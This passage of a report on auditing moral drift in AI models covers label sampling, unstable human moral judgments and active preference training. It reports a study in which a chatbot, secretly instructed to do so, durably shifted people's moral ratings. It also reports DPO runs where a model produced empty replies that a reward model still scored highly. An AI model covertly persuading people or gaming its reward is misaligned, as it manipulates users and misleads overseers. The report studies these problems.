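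Fogliato and colleagues tested such splits on an image classifier, mostly with ten groups based on its predicted chance of being right. Neyman allocation cut the squared error more than tenfold on some sets of images but gave no gain on others. It could do worse than simple random sampling, because it relies on a guess about how much the answers vary in each group. On one set of images, it gave too few labels to the group where the classifier seemed almost certain to be right, although the results there varied considerably. In theory, giving each group labels in proportion to its size never does worse than random sampling, and it didn't in their experiments.

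The equivalent mistake in a moral audit would be to trust the unchanged verdicts too much. A developer who guessed that people reject only one in 1,000 of them would use 449 labels on the changed verdicts. If the true rate were 4%, the standard error would be 0.80 points, no better than with a random sample.

### Small probabilities and zero probabilities

Suppose a developer goes further and gives each unchanged verdict a one-in-10,000 chance of being labelled, using nearly all the labels on flips. Each labelled case from the unchanged group then stands for 10,000 cases, a tenth of the pool. On average, the audit will find 0.38 rejections in this group (3,800/10,000). About two times in three it will find none, and the estimated level will be about 3%, all of it from flips. About one time in four it will find one, and the estimate will be about 13%. Occasionally it will find two or more,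 and the estimate will be at least 23%. These estimates average out to the correct 6.8%, but no single audit would come close to it, and the standard error is about 6.2 points.

A selection score can easily produce such a design by accident. For example, a low-confidence score is close to zero wherever the model is nearly certain, including where it is wrong.

Weighting can't help if a case's probability of being sent to a person is exactly zero. Its correction never enters the estimate, so the prediction f(x) is never checked. If all 1,000 labels went to flips, the labels would be the same whether people rejected none of the 95,000 unchanged verdicts or all of them, so the true level could be anywhere from 3% to 98%. The simplest kind of targeted query, sending people the 300 highest-scoring cases, gives every case below the cut-off a probability of zero.

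Zrnic and Candès deal with both problems by mixing the targeted rule with a uniform one:

π_mixed(x) = (1 − τ) · π(x) + τ · (labelling budget / N),

where τ is between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.5, a budget of 1,000 and a pool of 100,000, every case has at least a one-in-200 chance of reaching a person, so no label can stand for more than 200 cases. In the extreme design above, this would cut the standard error from 6.2 points to about 0.9.

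The choice of 0.5 is a default, and it comes with no guarantee of beating a random sample. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, published in November 2025, show how to choose the mixture from data. They usually multiply the two rules together instead of adding them,

π_τ(x) ∝ π(x)^(1−τ) · (labelling budget / N)^τ,

and keep the expected number of labels the same for every τ. A first batch of labels, which counts towards the budget, shows roughly how large the prediction errors are for different kinds of case. The developer then picks the τ that would give the smallest variance. Because those error estimates may themselves be poor, the method can also assume that they are wrong by up to a chosen amount, in whatever way would do the most damage, and pick the τ that copes best.

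If the developer can estimate the best τ accurately, the variance in large samples is no greater than with either the targeted rule or the uniform one. When the error estimates are unreliable, the method moves towards random sampling. Li and colleagues used the Pew survey again and deliberately trained the prediction model on little data. With the same number of labels, ordinary targeting then did worse than random selection, while the robust version did better than both.

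Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose which texts people should label, in studies of political bias in articles, politeness in online requests and misinformation in headlines. That confidence was often too high, which made ordinary targeting erratic, but the robust version was almost never worse than random selection. Its performance still depends on how much inaccuracy in the error estimates the developer allows for. They set this allowance by cross-validation and acknowledge that a poor choice can leave the sampling too close to uniform or too far from it.

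### Active testing

Researchers in machine learning have developed similar methods under the name active testing. The aim is to estimate a model's average loss on a pool, where the loss measures how wrong each answer is, using few labels. Kossen and colleagues draw cases one at a time and can update the probabilities after each label. If the m-th case drawn had probability q of being next, its loss gets the weight

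v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · ( 1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1 ),

where M is the labelling budget. When the N − m + 1 remaining cases are equally likely, the large bracket is zero and every weight is 1, as in an ordinary average. A case that was unlikely to be drawn gets a larger weight. Kossen and colleagues also give every case a minimum probability so that no weight can become enormous.

Ideally, the chance of drawing a case would be proportional to its loss. Since the loss is unknown before labelling, a separate "surrogate" model estimates it. The audited model's own uncertainty is a poor substitute, and in one test on photographs of clothing it did worse than random selection. A random forest, which is a simpler model and takes less compute, was the best surrogate in that test, probably because it made different mistakes from the audited model. With larger training sets and groups of neural networks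 as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on two easier sets of images and about half as many on a harder one.

A bad surrogate can still make active testing worse than useless. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine it with predictions like those of Zrnic and Candès. Another model predicts the label of every case, which gives a predicted loss for the whole pool. The estimator then replaces each labelled case's loss with

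loss − λ · (predicted loss − average predicted loss).

The bracket averages zero over the pool, so subtracting it adds no bias for a fixed λ. Subtracting it also removes much of the variation if the predictions are good. The table shows the median squared error, in millionths, after 500 labels in 1,000 runs of two of their tests.

| Method | Predicting a property of metabolic networks | Classifying CIFAR-10 images |
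|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 410 | 1,300 |
| Active testing alone | 14 | 2,500 |
| Zrnic and Candès | 45 | 98 |
| Active testing with predictions, λ = 0.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Active testing with predictions, λ = 1 | 4 | 170 |

On the images, active testing alone had almost twice the error of random selection, and its 90% confidence intervals contained the true loss in only 68% of runs. Adding predictions cut its error by a factor of 15 to 25 and raised the intervals' coverage to about 90%. On the metabolic networks, active testing already worked well and the predictions helped less. Including predictions is a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know how good the surrogate is, though all these tests had correct labels and fairly strong predictors.

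The gains on language models have been smaller. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (August 2025), Berrada, Kossen and colleagues estimated the loss of Llama 2 models on four tasks: classifying film reviews, financial news, hate speech, and sentences as subjective or objective. The surrogate was a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and they never updated it. The estimation error was 32% lower on average than with random selection, typically 25% to 50% lower and at best 80% lower. Under random selection, squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so matching a 32% reduction would take almost 50% more labels.

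The surrogate could be much smaller than the model under test, as a version with 7 billion parameters worked well for one with 70 billion. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small Qwen model to guide testing of a larger one on exam questions, where 144 labels were as useful as 200. The gains were largest with small budgets. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also finds that the saving depends on the budget and on how informative the scores are.

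Of the tasks tested, hate speech is the closest to moral judgment. A developer who wants to know the level of disagreement on moral cases can probably expect savings similar to those on language models, perhaps a third of the labels. Targeting flips can save far more when only the change in disagreement matters.

Active testing failed in one of Berrada and colleagues' settings, which used film reviews and a 70-billion-parameter model as both surrogate and target. They found that 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest loss had the wrong label. When they removed these and other high-loss reviews, the failure disappeared. Both models were probably confident and right about the mislabelled reviews, so each of these reviews had a small chance of being drawn and a large weight if it was.

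Wrong labels would cause the same problem in the 1,000-label audit. If one person carelessly rejects an unchanged verdict, the estimated level rises by 0.24 points, compared with less than 0.01 points for a flipped verdict.

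## Can people's answers to the selected cases be relied on?

The calculations so far have treated each human label as correct. But people disagree with each other about moral cases, and the same person may give a different answer a week later. Both problems are worse on hard cases, which a selection score will probably rank highly.

### Cases that divide people

Suppose the model's verdict on the secret recording flips from "wrong" to "acceptable", and a share q of people would call it wrong. The developer asks one randomly chosen person. D, the loss of agreement, is 1 with probability q and −1 with probability 1 − q, so on average it is

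q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

If 95% of people call the recording wrong, the average is 0.9, and a single label will almost always show that the revision was for the worse. If people are evenly split, the average is 0, which means the revision moved the model neither closer to people nor further away, but the developer's one label will still be 1 or −1.

Models seem to match people least well on cases like these. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compared ten models' answers with Reddit users' comments on 1,618 everyday dilemmas, about 32 comments on each. It measured the gap between the share of people and the share of a model's answers that called the behaviour acceptable. For the GPT models, which did best individually, the gap averaged 0.25 overall and 0.34 on dilemmas where people split almost evenly. Pooling the answers of all ten models reduced these figures only to 0.22 and about 0.3.

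Part of that rise comes from how the gap is calculated. A model that always gives the majority's verdict has a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.5 when only half do, so any model that commits to one verdict will look worse where people are divided. On many of the dilemmas where a model seems furthest from human judgment, no single verdict could have satisfied most people.

Whether low confidence picks out these dilemmas depends on how the model was trained. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, used three collections of tweets, Reddit posts and arguments in which several people had marked the moral values each text expressed, such as care, fairness or loyalty. They trained some models on the majority's label and others on the full spread of labels. The uncertainty of RoBERTa, a small language model, matched human disagreement best when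 it was trained on the full spread. Both the people and these better-calibrated models tended to be less certain about complex or emotionally charged texts.

Naming the value in a tweet is a different task from judging an action, but the finding suggests that a self-revising model's uncertainty may be a poor guide to people's. The model is trained towards one preferred verdict per case, which is closer to training on the majority's label than on the spread of answers. To predict which cases will divide people, a developer could train a separate small model on past spreads. Features of the text alone won't be enough, because they explained only about 18% of the variation in disagreement on the tweets, 10% on the Reddit posts and 3% on the arguments.

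Skipping the divided cases isn't a good solution, because people's views on them count towards the model's agreement like any others. Answers to these cases are also hard to predict, so the sampling rule from Zrnic and Candès would send people more of them.

### The same person on another day

Moral surveys usually ask each person once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions up to ten times over two weeks. In each session, participants read 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs came back in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a different order so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. These are two of the repeated pairs from the second study:

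| | Easy pair: patient A | Easy pair: patient B | Hard pair: patient A | Hard pair: patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work afterwards | 30 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Normal | Overweight |
| Share of answers choosing this patient | 99.2% | 0.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% |

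People departed from their own usual answer 1% of the time on the easy pair and 14% of the time on the hard pair. Boerstler and colleagues put the overall rate for controversial pairs at around 10% to 18%, though the averages for individual pairs were 5% to 10% in the first study and 12% to 14% in the second. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to each of the six pairs, while some split their answers to a controversial pair evenly.

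Close calls explained the changes better than carelessness did. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight they gave each characteristic, then scored both patients with those weights. The closer the two scores were, the less stable the answer (the gap and stability had a correlation of 0.43 on the controversial pairs). People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6. When a screen asked them to confirm each choice, they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. A developer therefore can't expect to solve the problem by telling judges to slow down.

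Judging whether an action is wrong is a different task from choosing between two patients. The closest figure for how often people change that kind of judgment comes from a 2023 study that Boerstler and colleagues cite, in which between 8% and 20% of participants changed their minds about whether some people should be sacrificed to save others.

Changes like these would make moral drift look smaller than it is. In the earlier example, 5% of verdicts flipped and people sided with the old version on 60% of the flips, so agreement fell by one percentage point. Now suppose that each judge gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time. The old version's share of the answers becomes

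0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 57.2%,

and the measured fall is 0.72 points. The developer would need about twice as many labels to detect it. The bias goes the other way for the level of disagreement. If judges slip on just 1% of the unchanged verdicts, the estimated share of verdicts that people reject rises from 6.8% to about 7.7%, because mistaken rejections of good verdicts greatly outnumber mistaken approvals of bad ones.

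This assumes that a person's usual answer is their real view and any other answer is a slip. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) examined that assumption in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger kidney study of 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. Answers to repeated pairs changed 6% to 20% of the time on average, and again more often on harder pairs. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The longer the time between two sessions, the less similar the two models were, which random slips alone wouldn't produce.

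Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning, taking fewer characteristics into account by the end. Others fluctuated without a clear pattern. A developer should average out the fluctuations, but a person who has thought harder about kidney allocation and reached a new view has arguably given a better answer the second time. A developer can't tell from the choices alone which has happened, and Keswani and colleagues leave open whether an AI system should follow the earlier answer, the later one or something else.

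### How a stream of cases can change the judge

A judge's standards may also depend on the cases they have just seen. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a natural remedy for itching.

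For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, that share began to fall after the first 96 proposals and ended at about 4%. By the end, the second group rejected ambiguous proposals more often than at the start, while the first group's standards had stayed the same. The paper's abstract calls the newly rejected requests "innocuous", which slightly overstates the finding, since the shift was in the ambiguous proposals.

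The effect was hard to stop in other experiments, where people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rare, people called more of the purplish ones blue, even when Levari and colleagues had warned them that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue. All these variations used dots, so warnings or payment might work better on moral cases.

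The ethics result has less support from replications than the result for dots:

- **Ethics.** Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, repeated both the ethics task and the dots task with 60 younger and 60 older adults. The effect was weaker in the older group on both tasks. Levari was one of the researchers, so this was not an independent replication.
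- **Dots.** *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that replicated the colour result. In FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page on which psychologists organise replications, a researcher wrote in March 2026 of having successfully reproduced the first dots experiment, but added that a student had failed to replicate it with online participants. "Reproduced" often means rerunning the original analysis on the original data, so the success may not have involved any new participants.
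- **Other judgments.** In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, people's idea of mental illness widened as clear symptoms became rarer, though the effects were small. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, found no significant effect in a study of how 201 young women judged body size. The original study, with 419 participants, had found one. Clearer Thinking thinks its own result is weak evidence against the effect, because the design showed too few of the borderline images.

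Feedback may be the most important difference between these experiments and other work on rare events. People who search X-ray images for weapons tend to miss more of them when weapons are rare, which is the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) produced both results with the same dots in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. As blue dots became rare, people called more borderline dots blue if they got no feedback, and fewer if the computer told them after each answer whether they had been right. Moral judges get no such feedback because there is no answer key.

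Nobody has tested whether targeted queries have this effect on moral judges, so what follows is inference. A developer who sends people only flips removes most of the clear cases they would otherwise see. If the clearly wrong cases disappear, as the unethical proposals did, judges may start to call more borderline cases wrong. But targeting probably removes clearly acceptable cases too, which might cancel the effect, and none of the experiments removed both kinds of clear case.

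If the stream changes how strictly people judge, the resulting error in a measurement of change depends on the direction of the flips. Suppose that all 5,000 flips in the example go from "wrong" to "acceptable", and that the stream raises the share of these cases that judges call wrong from 60% to 65%. The measured fall in agreement would rise from 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points, with no further change in the model or in public opinion. If half the flips went in each direction, the extra strictness would favour the old version on one half and the new version on the other, and the two errors would cancel.

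The wording of the question matters too. Suppose the developer shows judges the model's verdicts and asks whether to approve them. As the model improves, bad verdicts may become rare, and judges could become stricter, so the model would seem to stop improving. A first round full of bad verdicts could instead make judges too lenient.

### Reading the model's argument first

A developer might want to show judges the model's reasoning, because it could contain something they had overlooked, such as the law on recording conversations. But the model's argument could also change the judgment the developer is trying to measure.

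In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (April 2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the actions with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the action above 5, and for strictness if the rating was below 5.

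| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot kept to other topics (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the attempt to persuade them.

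One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people give them a second time. The control condition couldn't be used to measure the size of this effect, because its ratings began near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled the effect out, but the test would have been more convincing if the chatbot had sometimes argued away from the middle. The study was also small, and it measured ratings of particular actions, which are narrower than the "moral values" in its title.

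Even so, it is a good reason to collect the human verdict before the judge reads anything from the model. The new version's argument for allowing the secret recording may have come out of several rounds in which the model kept whatever it found most persuasive. If the judge reads that argument and agrees, the developer can't tell whether the revision brought the model closer to people's views or the argument changed the judge's view. If that change lasts for weeks, it may also affect the judge's answers in the next round.

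The developer can still find out what people think on reflection by asking each judge for a verdict twice, before and after reading the best arguments on both sides. Only the first answer should count towards drift, but a large difference between the two would be worth investigating. Asking twice might double the time each case takes. It also can't undo earlier influence, since some judges will already have discussed similar dilemmas with the model they are checking. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users.

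### Safeguards and their costs

**Mixing in ordinary cases** keeps judges from seeing only disputed ones. A developer who already splits 1,000 labels between 300 flips and 700 unchanged verdicts can shuffle the two groups together without needing more labels or losing precision. A developer who cares only about change would otherwise use all 1,000 labels on flips. Replacing half of these with ordinary cases raises the standard error of the change from 0.15 to 0.22 percentage points.

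Including some very clear cases may also help. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the range of the rarer category widened as its members became less common. For moral cases, that might mean adding a few examples of serious cruelty or fraud. Twenty of them would use 2% of the budget and contribute almost nothing to the estimate of drift. The developer should leave them out of that estimate because they did not come from the random draw.

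Judges who know which verdict comes from the later version of the model may assume that it is an improvement, or may look for signs of decline. It is easy to hide this from them. The simplest way is to show judges only the case and ask for their own verdict, which the developer then compares with the verdicts of both versions. However, judges then can't notice when the model's explanation has become worse but its verdict has stayed the same. Checking explanations requires a second stage, in which judges see both explanations in random order and without labels.

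**Repeating some cases** gives the developer a null test for people. If 100 of the 1,000 labels go to cases that the same judge answered a week earlier, and 20 of those answers change, the estimated rate of change is 20%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to show roughly how far the judges' inconsistency has shrunk the measured drift. The repeats use a tenth of the label budget, and the developer also has to persuade judges to return. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, only 29 of the 82 people recruited answered every question in all ten sessions. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions. The people who stay may differ from those who leave.

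**Asking several judges about each case** is worthwhile for some purposes but makes the measurement of drift less precise. Suppose that 80% of people side with the old version on two thirds of the flips, and 20% do on the rest, which gives the same overall 60% as before. The developer has 600 labels for flips:

| How the 600 labels are spent | Flips covered | Standard error of the change | Chance of finding the majority view on a given flip |
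|---|---|---|---|
| One judge per flip | 600 | 0.20 points | 80% |
| Three judges per flip | 200 | 0.26 points | 90% |
| Five judges per flip | 120 | 0.31 points | 94% |

Having more judges answer the same flip reduces the uncertainty about that flip, but the developer learns about fewer flips. One judge per case is therefore best for measuring drift across the pool. Several judges are better when the answer to a particular case matters, such as when the developer plans to correct the model's verdict on it.

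**Recording the spread of answers** avoids exaggerating small majorities. Suppose 55% of people side with the old version on each of the 5,000 flips. If the majority decides each case, the old version wins all of them and agreement falls by five percentage points, whereas counting every person's answer gives a fall of only half a point. The second figure better describes how the model has moved in relation to people, most of whom would barely notice the difference. If the developer draws judges at random, one label per case gives the right average. Estimating the spread on an individual case takes several judges, and it doesn't give the developer a single answer to treat as correct in training.

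The spread also depends on who the judges are. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) tested methods that choose both a case and a person to label it. One method picks the person who has most often given the rarest label, and another picks the person whose past labels differ most from those of the other people available. The researchers simulated the process with existing labels and trained a small language model to predict the distribution of people's answers.

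Choosing which people to ask helped most on a set of 990 chatbot conversations, each with safety judgments from about 73 people. Methods that asked one person at a time needed 30% to 38% fewer labels than using them all. Choosing only the cases, and then collecting everyone's judgment on each, saved almost nothing. But picking the person *at random* saved 37%, about one point less than the best deliberate method. Most of the saving evidently came from not asking everyone about the same conversation.

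On tweets with about four moral labels each, choosing whom to ask saved at most 6%, while choosing uncertain cases and collecting all their labels saved 13%. On social media comments with about three labels each, choosing whom to ask had no clear advantage over choosing cases alone. Each text had so few labels that there were few people to choose from.

Deliberate selection improved the model's predictions for the people whose views it had predicted worst, but it gave a distorted picture of the whole group. Late in the process, labels collected at random showed roughly the right amount of disagreement on 64% of the conversations. Selecting the people who differed most from the others lowered this to 17%, mainly because it overstated the disagreement.

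A developer auditing drift should therefore draw judges at random from the population whose agreement it reports. If it wants extra labels from a small group, such as people with dementia or their carers for the case of the lie about the dead wife, it can recruit more of them and weight their answers down according to their known chance of selection, as it does with flips. The extra recruits make the estimate of that group's views more precise but leave fewer labels for everyone else.

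## Does retraining on the selected cases correct the model better?

A developer who discovers moral drift already has human labels on the cases that revealed it and can retrain the model on them, but labels on other cases might correct it better. The proof that labeling flips reduces the number of labels needed applies to measuring a change between two versions, not to correcting the model. Experiments on correction have had conflicting results.

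### Why measuring drift is easier than correcting it

In the pool of 100,000 cases, 5,000 verdicts flipped, and people sided with the old version on 3,000 of them. To measure the one-point loss, the developer only needs to estimate the share of flips that people reject, which is 60% here. The developer can estimate it to within about four percentage points by collecting labels on 600 random flips, whether or not the rejected flips have anything in common.

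To correct the model, the developer has to know which flips people reject. Going back to the old version would restore 3,000 verdicts that people prefer but undo 2,000 improvements, for a gain of one point. Reversing only the 360 rejected flips that were labelled would gain 0.36 points. A model that reversed all 3,000 bad flips and kept all 2,000 good ones would gain three points, but most of those flips are unlabelled, so it would have to get them right by learning from labels on other cases.

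If the new version has simply stopped giving weight to consent, a few dozen labels on cases like the secret recording may be enough to restore that weight everywhere. But the rejected flips could also be a mixture of cases about recordings, missed weddings and lies to sick people, each with a different reason. Each label would then correct little beyond its own case, although the 600 labels would measure the drift just as well as if the flips shared one cause.

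The search for a limit on doctors' gifts needed few questions because all the amounts lie on one scale, so an answer about £90 also settles the answer for many other amounts. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the general result for a single threshold and error-free answers. If the learned rule may be wrong on a share ε of cases, learning it takes on the order of 1/ε labels with random examples but only about log(1/ε) with well-chosen ones. Price and Zhou (2023) point out in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* that active learning needs exponentially fewer labels for some families of rules but offers little or no improvement for others.

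*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proves more generally that a specially designed algorithm needs fewer labels than random sampling even when no rule in the family is perfect, at least in the leading term of the formula for the number of labels. The saving depends on the error rate of the best rule. If that rule would disagree with people on 5% of cases, the leading term shrinks to roughly a twentieth, up to a constant factor. If it would disagree on 40%, most of the saving disappears. Choosing cases carefully would therefore help least on cases that divide people, because every rule has a high error rate there. The theorem covers only this algorithm and a fixed set of human views, so it does not apply to fine-tuning a language model on cases where it reversed its own verdict.

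Retraining can also make correct verdicts wrong. Suppose it fixes 1,000 of the bad flips but also reverses 2% of the 95,000 verdicts that hadn't flipped, which is 1,900 cases. People accepted 96% of those, so 1,824 verdicts become wrong and only 76 become right. Overall agreement falls by about 0.75 points, even though the model has improved on the kind of case it was trained on. A developer who split the audit's labels between flips and unchanged verdicts can reduce this risk by training on both, because the labels on unchanged verdicts show the model some verdicts it should keep.

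### Simulated judges whose views change

The most direct study of active learning for moral preferences is a simulation by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They argue that active learning relies on three assumptions that moral judgments may violate: that preferences are stable and don't depend on the order of the questions, that the learner uses the right class of model, and that answers contain little noise.

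Their simulated judges decide which of two patients should get a kidney. A judge gives each patient a score,

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

and picks the patient with the higher one. Each x is a feature of the patient, such as years on the waiting list, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each w is the weight that the judge gives to that feature, drawn at random between −1 and 1. Every setting had 50 simulated judges, and the number of features ranged from 3 to 15. A judge answered between 5 and 50 comparisons, and after each answer the program fitted a linear rule to all the answers so far. Keswani and colleagues then checked how often the rule agreed with the judge on 1,000 new comparisons.

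They chose the comparisons in three ways. One was random. A boundary method took 1,000 candidate pairs and selected the one that the current rule found hardest to decide. A Bayesian method selected the pair with the highest BALD score, the measure of committee disagreement that subtracts each member's own uncertainty. When the judges met all three assumptions, both active methods beat random questions throughout. Keswani and colleagues then broke the assumptions one at a time:

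| Assumption broken | Active learning beat random questions | Active learning did no better, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preferences | With 5 features (usually only the Bayesian method), or when the change was small | With 10 features and a late or drastic change |
| Right class of model | When the rule missed only a few features or interactions between them | When the judge used if-then rules on a few features, or the rule missed many features |
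| Limited noise | When noise affected the answers but not the weights (mainly the Bayesian method) | When noise affected the weights, unless it was very small |

Each simulated judge changed preferences once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some judges dropped every feature but one, some went from using one feature to using all of them, and some switched to a completely new set of weights. With five features, the Bayesian method typically outperformed random questions again within 10 to 20 comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often matched or trailed random questions for the rest of the session. But both recovered well when a judge only narrowed their attention to the four most important features.

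Active learning is more vulnerable to changes in a judge's views because it uses the early answers twice, to fit the rule and to choose the next question. After a change, it keeps selecting questions suited to learning the old weights. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring early answers or giving them less weight, but a developer would have to know that the judge's views had been unstable.

The results on model class probably matter less for a language model, which can learn if-then rules and interactions that a linear rule can't. Missing information is still a problem, because a judge may call the secret recording wrong based on what they imagine about the workplace, and retraining on the text of the case won't teach the model that reason.

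### Why only one kind of noise was harmless

The simulation had two kinds of noise. Response noise keeps the judge's weights the same but adds a random amount to the difference between the two patients' scores, which can change a close decision but rarely a clear one. With preference noise, the judge's weights vary slightly at random from one comparison to the next, so the judge might care more about dependents in one comparison and more about waiting time in another.

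The Bayesian method worked well under response noise. At σ = 2, it was ahead of random questions after only 20 comparisons. The boundary method lost its advantage as response noise grew, probably because it selects the closest decisions, which response noise disturbs most. With preference noise, neither method did noticeably better than random questions at almost every noise level.

The contrast may arise because the Bayesian method tends to choose the comparisons where preference noise is strongest. Each change in the weights is multiplied by the difference between the two patients, so it has a bigger effect when they are very different. Uncertainty about the weights also matters most for these pairs, which is why the method tends to choose them.

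But the contrast may come partly from a difference in the amount of noise. At σ = 1, response noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference between the scores. Preference noise at the same σ adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 4 if the patients' features are spread evenly over the ten-point scale. With five features, the true difference between two random patients has a standard deviation of only about 5, so the preference noise is nearly as large as the difference the program is trying to learn. A fairer test would match the two kinds of noise by how often they change a judge's answer.

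Real people seem to have some of both, since they change their answers most often on close calls but their weights also appear to shift between sessions. In the 2025 kidney study, Keswani and colleagues also found that models trained on unstable participants' answers had error rates 5% to 16% higher than those trained on stable participants' answers. That study didn't compare active with random questions, and the 2024 simulation had no human participants.

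Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, came closer to testing this with people. They had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes about when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and then predict the same people's answers to new scenarios. Its predictions were better with the questioning than without it. Li and colleagues had no ready-made pool of cases for this topic, so they didn't compare selected cases with random ones. In exploratory trials where models stood in for the people, they found no significant difference between choosing examples at random, by uncertainty or for diversity. Those trials are weak evidence about morality, because the models imitated people poorly on the moral questions.

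### Two studies of language models

Studies of retraining on selected cases have mostly used preferences between two answers to the same prompt. A common training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In online DPO, the current version of the model writes new answers in every round, so the process is fairly similar to a self-revision loop with outside labels.

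Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, published in April 2026, found no consistent gain from choosing the pairs. Their selection rule first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write. Among the answers to those prompts, it then chose the pairs with the largest gap in quality, as estimated by the model itself. They tested four small models on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, with labels from three reward models (models trained to score answers) and from the GPT-5 family. The table shows how often a GPT-5 model preferred the trained model's answers to those of the version before DPO:

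| Task and labeller | Model | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions, GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |

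Random selection was ahead in all six comparisons. Results for the reward models were more mixed. Non-random selection was also slower. Each round of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds instead of 9.

Oh and colleagues identify only one benefit of selection, which is that a fragile model collapses less often. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy on standard tests of general ability fell by 10 points with one reward model and 12 with another. With selected pairs, it barely changed. These figures are averages over three runs with a very wide spread, so a single bad run could account for most of either drop. The advantage didn't carry over to the instruction task, where Gemma lost more than 9 points under both methods with one reward model. With another, Llama lost 9 points with selected pairs and gained 1 with random ones.

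A bad labeller can do more damage than a bad selection rule. In one Gemma run, the replies got shorter until all 16 that the researchers sampled were empty, but the reward model still rated the trained model above the starting version more than 70% of the time.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, reported better results for selection. In each round, the model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 possible pairs, and the selection rule chose 50 of them for labelling. The rule computes how training on each pair would change the model's weights and gives priority to pairs that would change them strongly in directions that earlier labels haven't covered. On two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B got higher average rewards with this rule than with random selection or two rival rules.

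The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lin and colleagues compared their method with others, including the 2024 method on which Oh and colleagues based their rule. The 2024 method did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues think it fails in later rounds because the model often already ranks pairs with a large estimated gap correctly. Oh and colleagues didn't test a rule that favours variety, so they may simply have tested a weaker rule.

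The labels may explain some of the difference too. Lin and colleagues used the same reward model to label the training data and to score the trained model. On the question-answering task, this was the DeBERTa model that Oh and colleagues chose as an example of a weak labeller. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, some models learned to produce answers it preferred more than 90% of the time while losing over 10 points of general ability. Some of the gain from ActiveDPO could therefore come from learning the reward model's flaws faster. Lin and colleagues measured only rewards and win rates, so their results can't rule this out.

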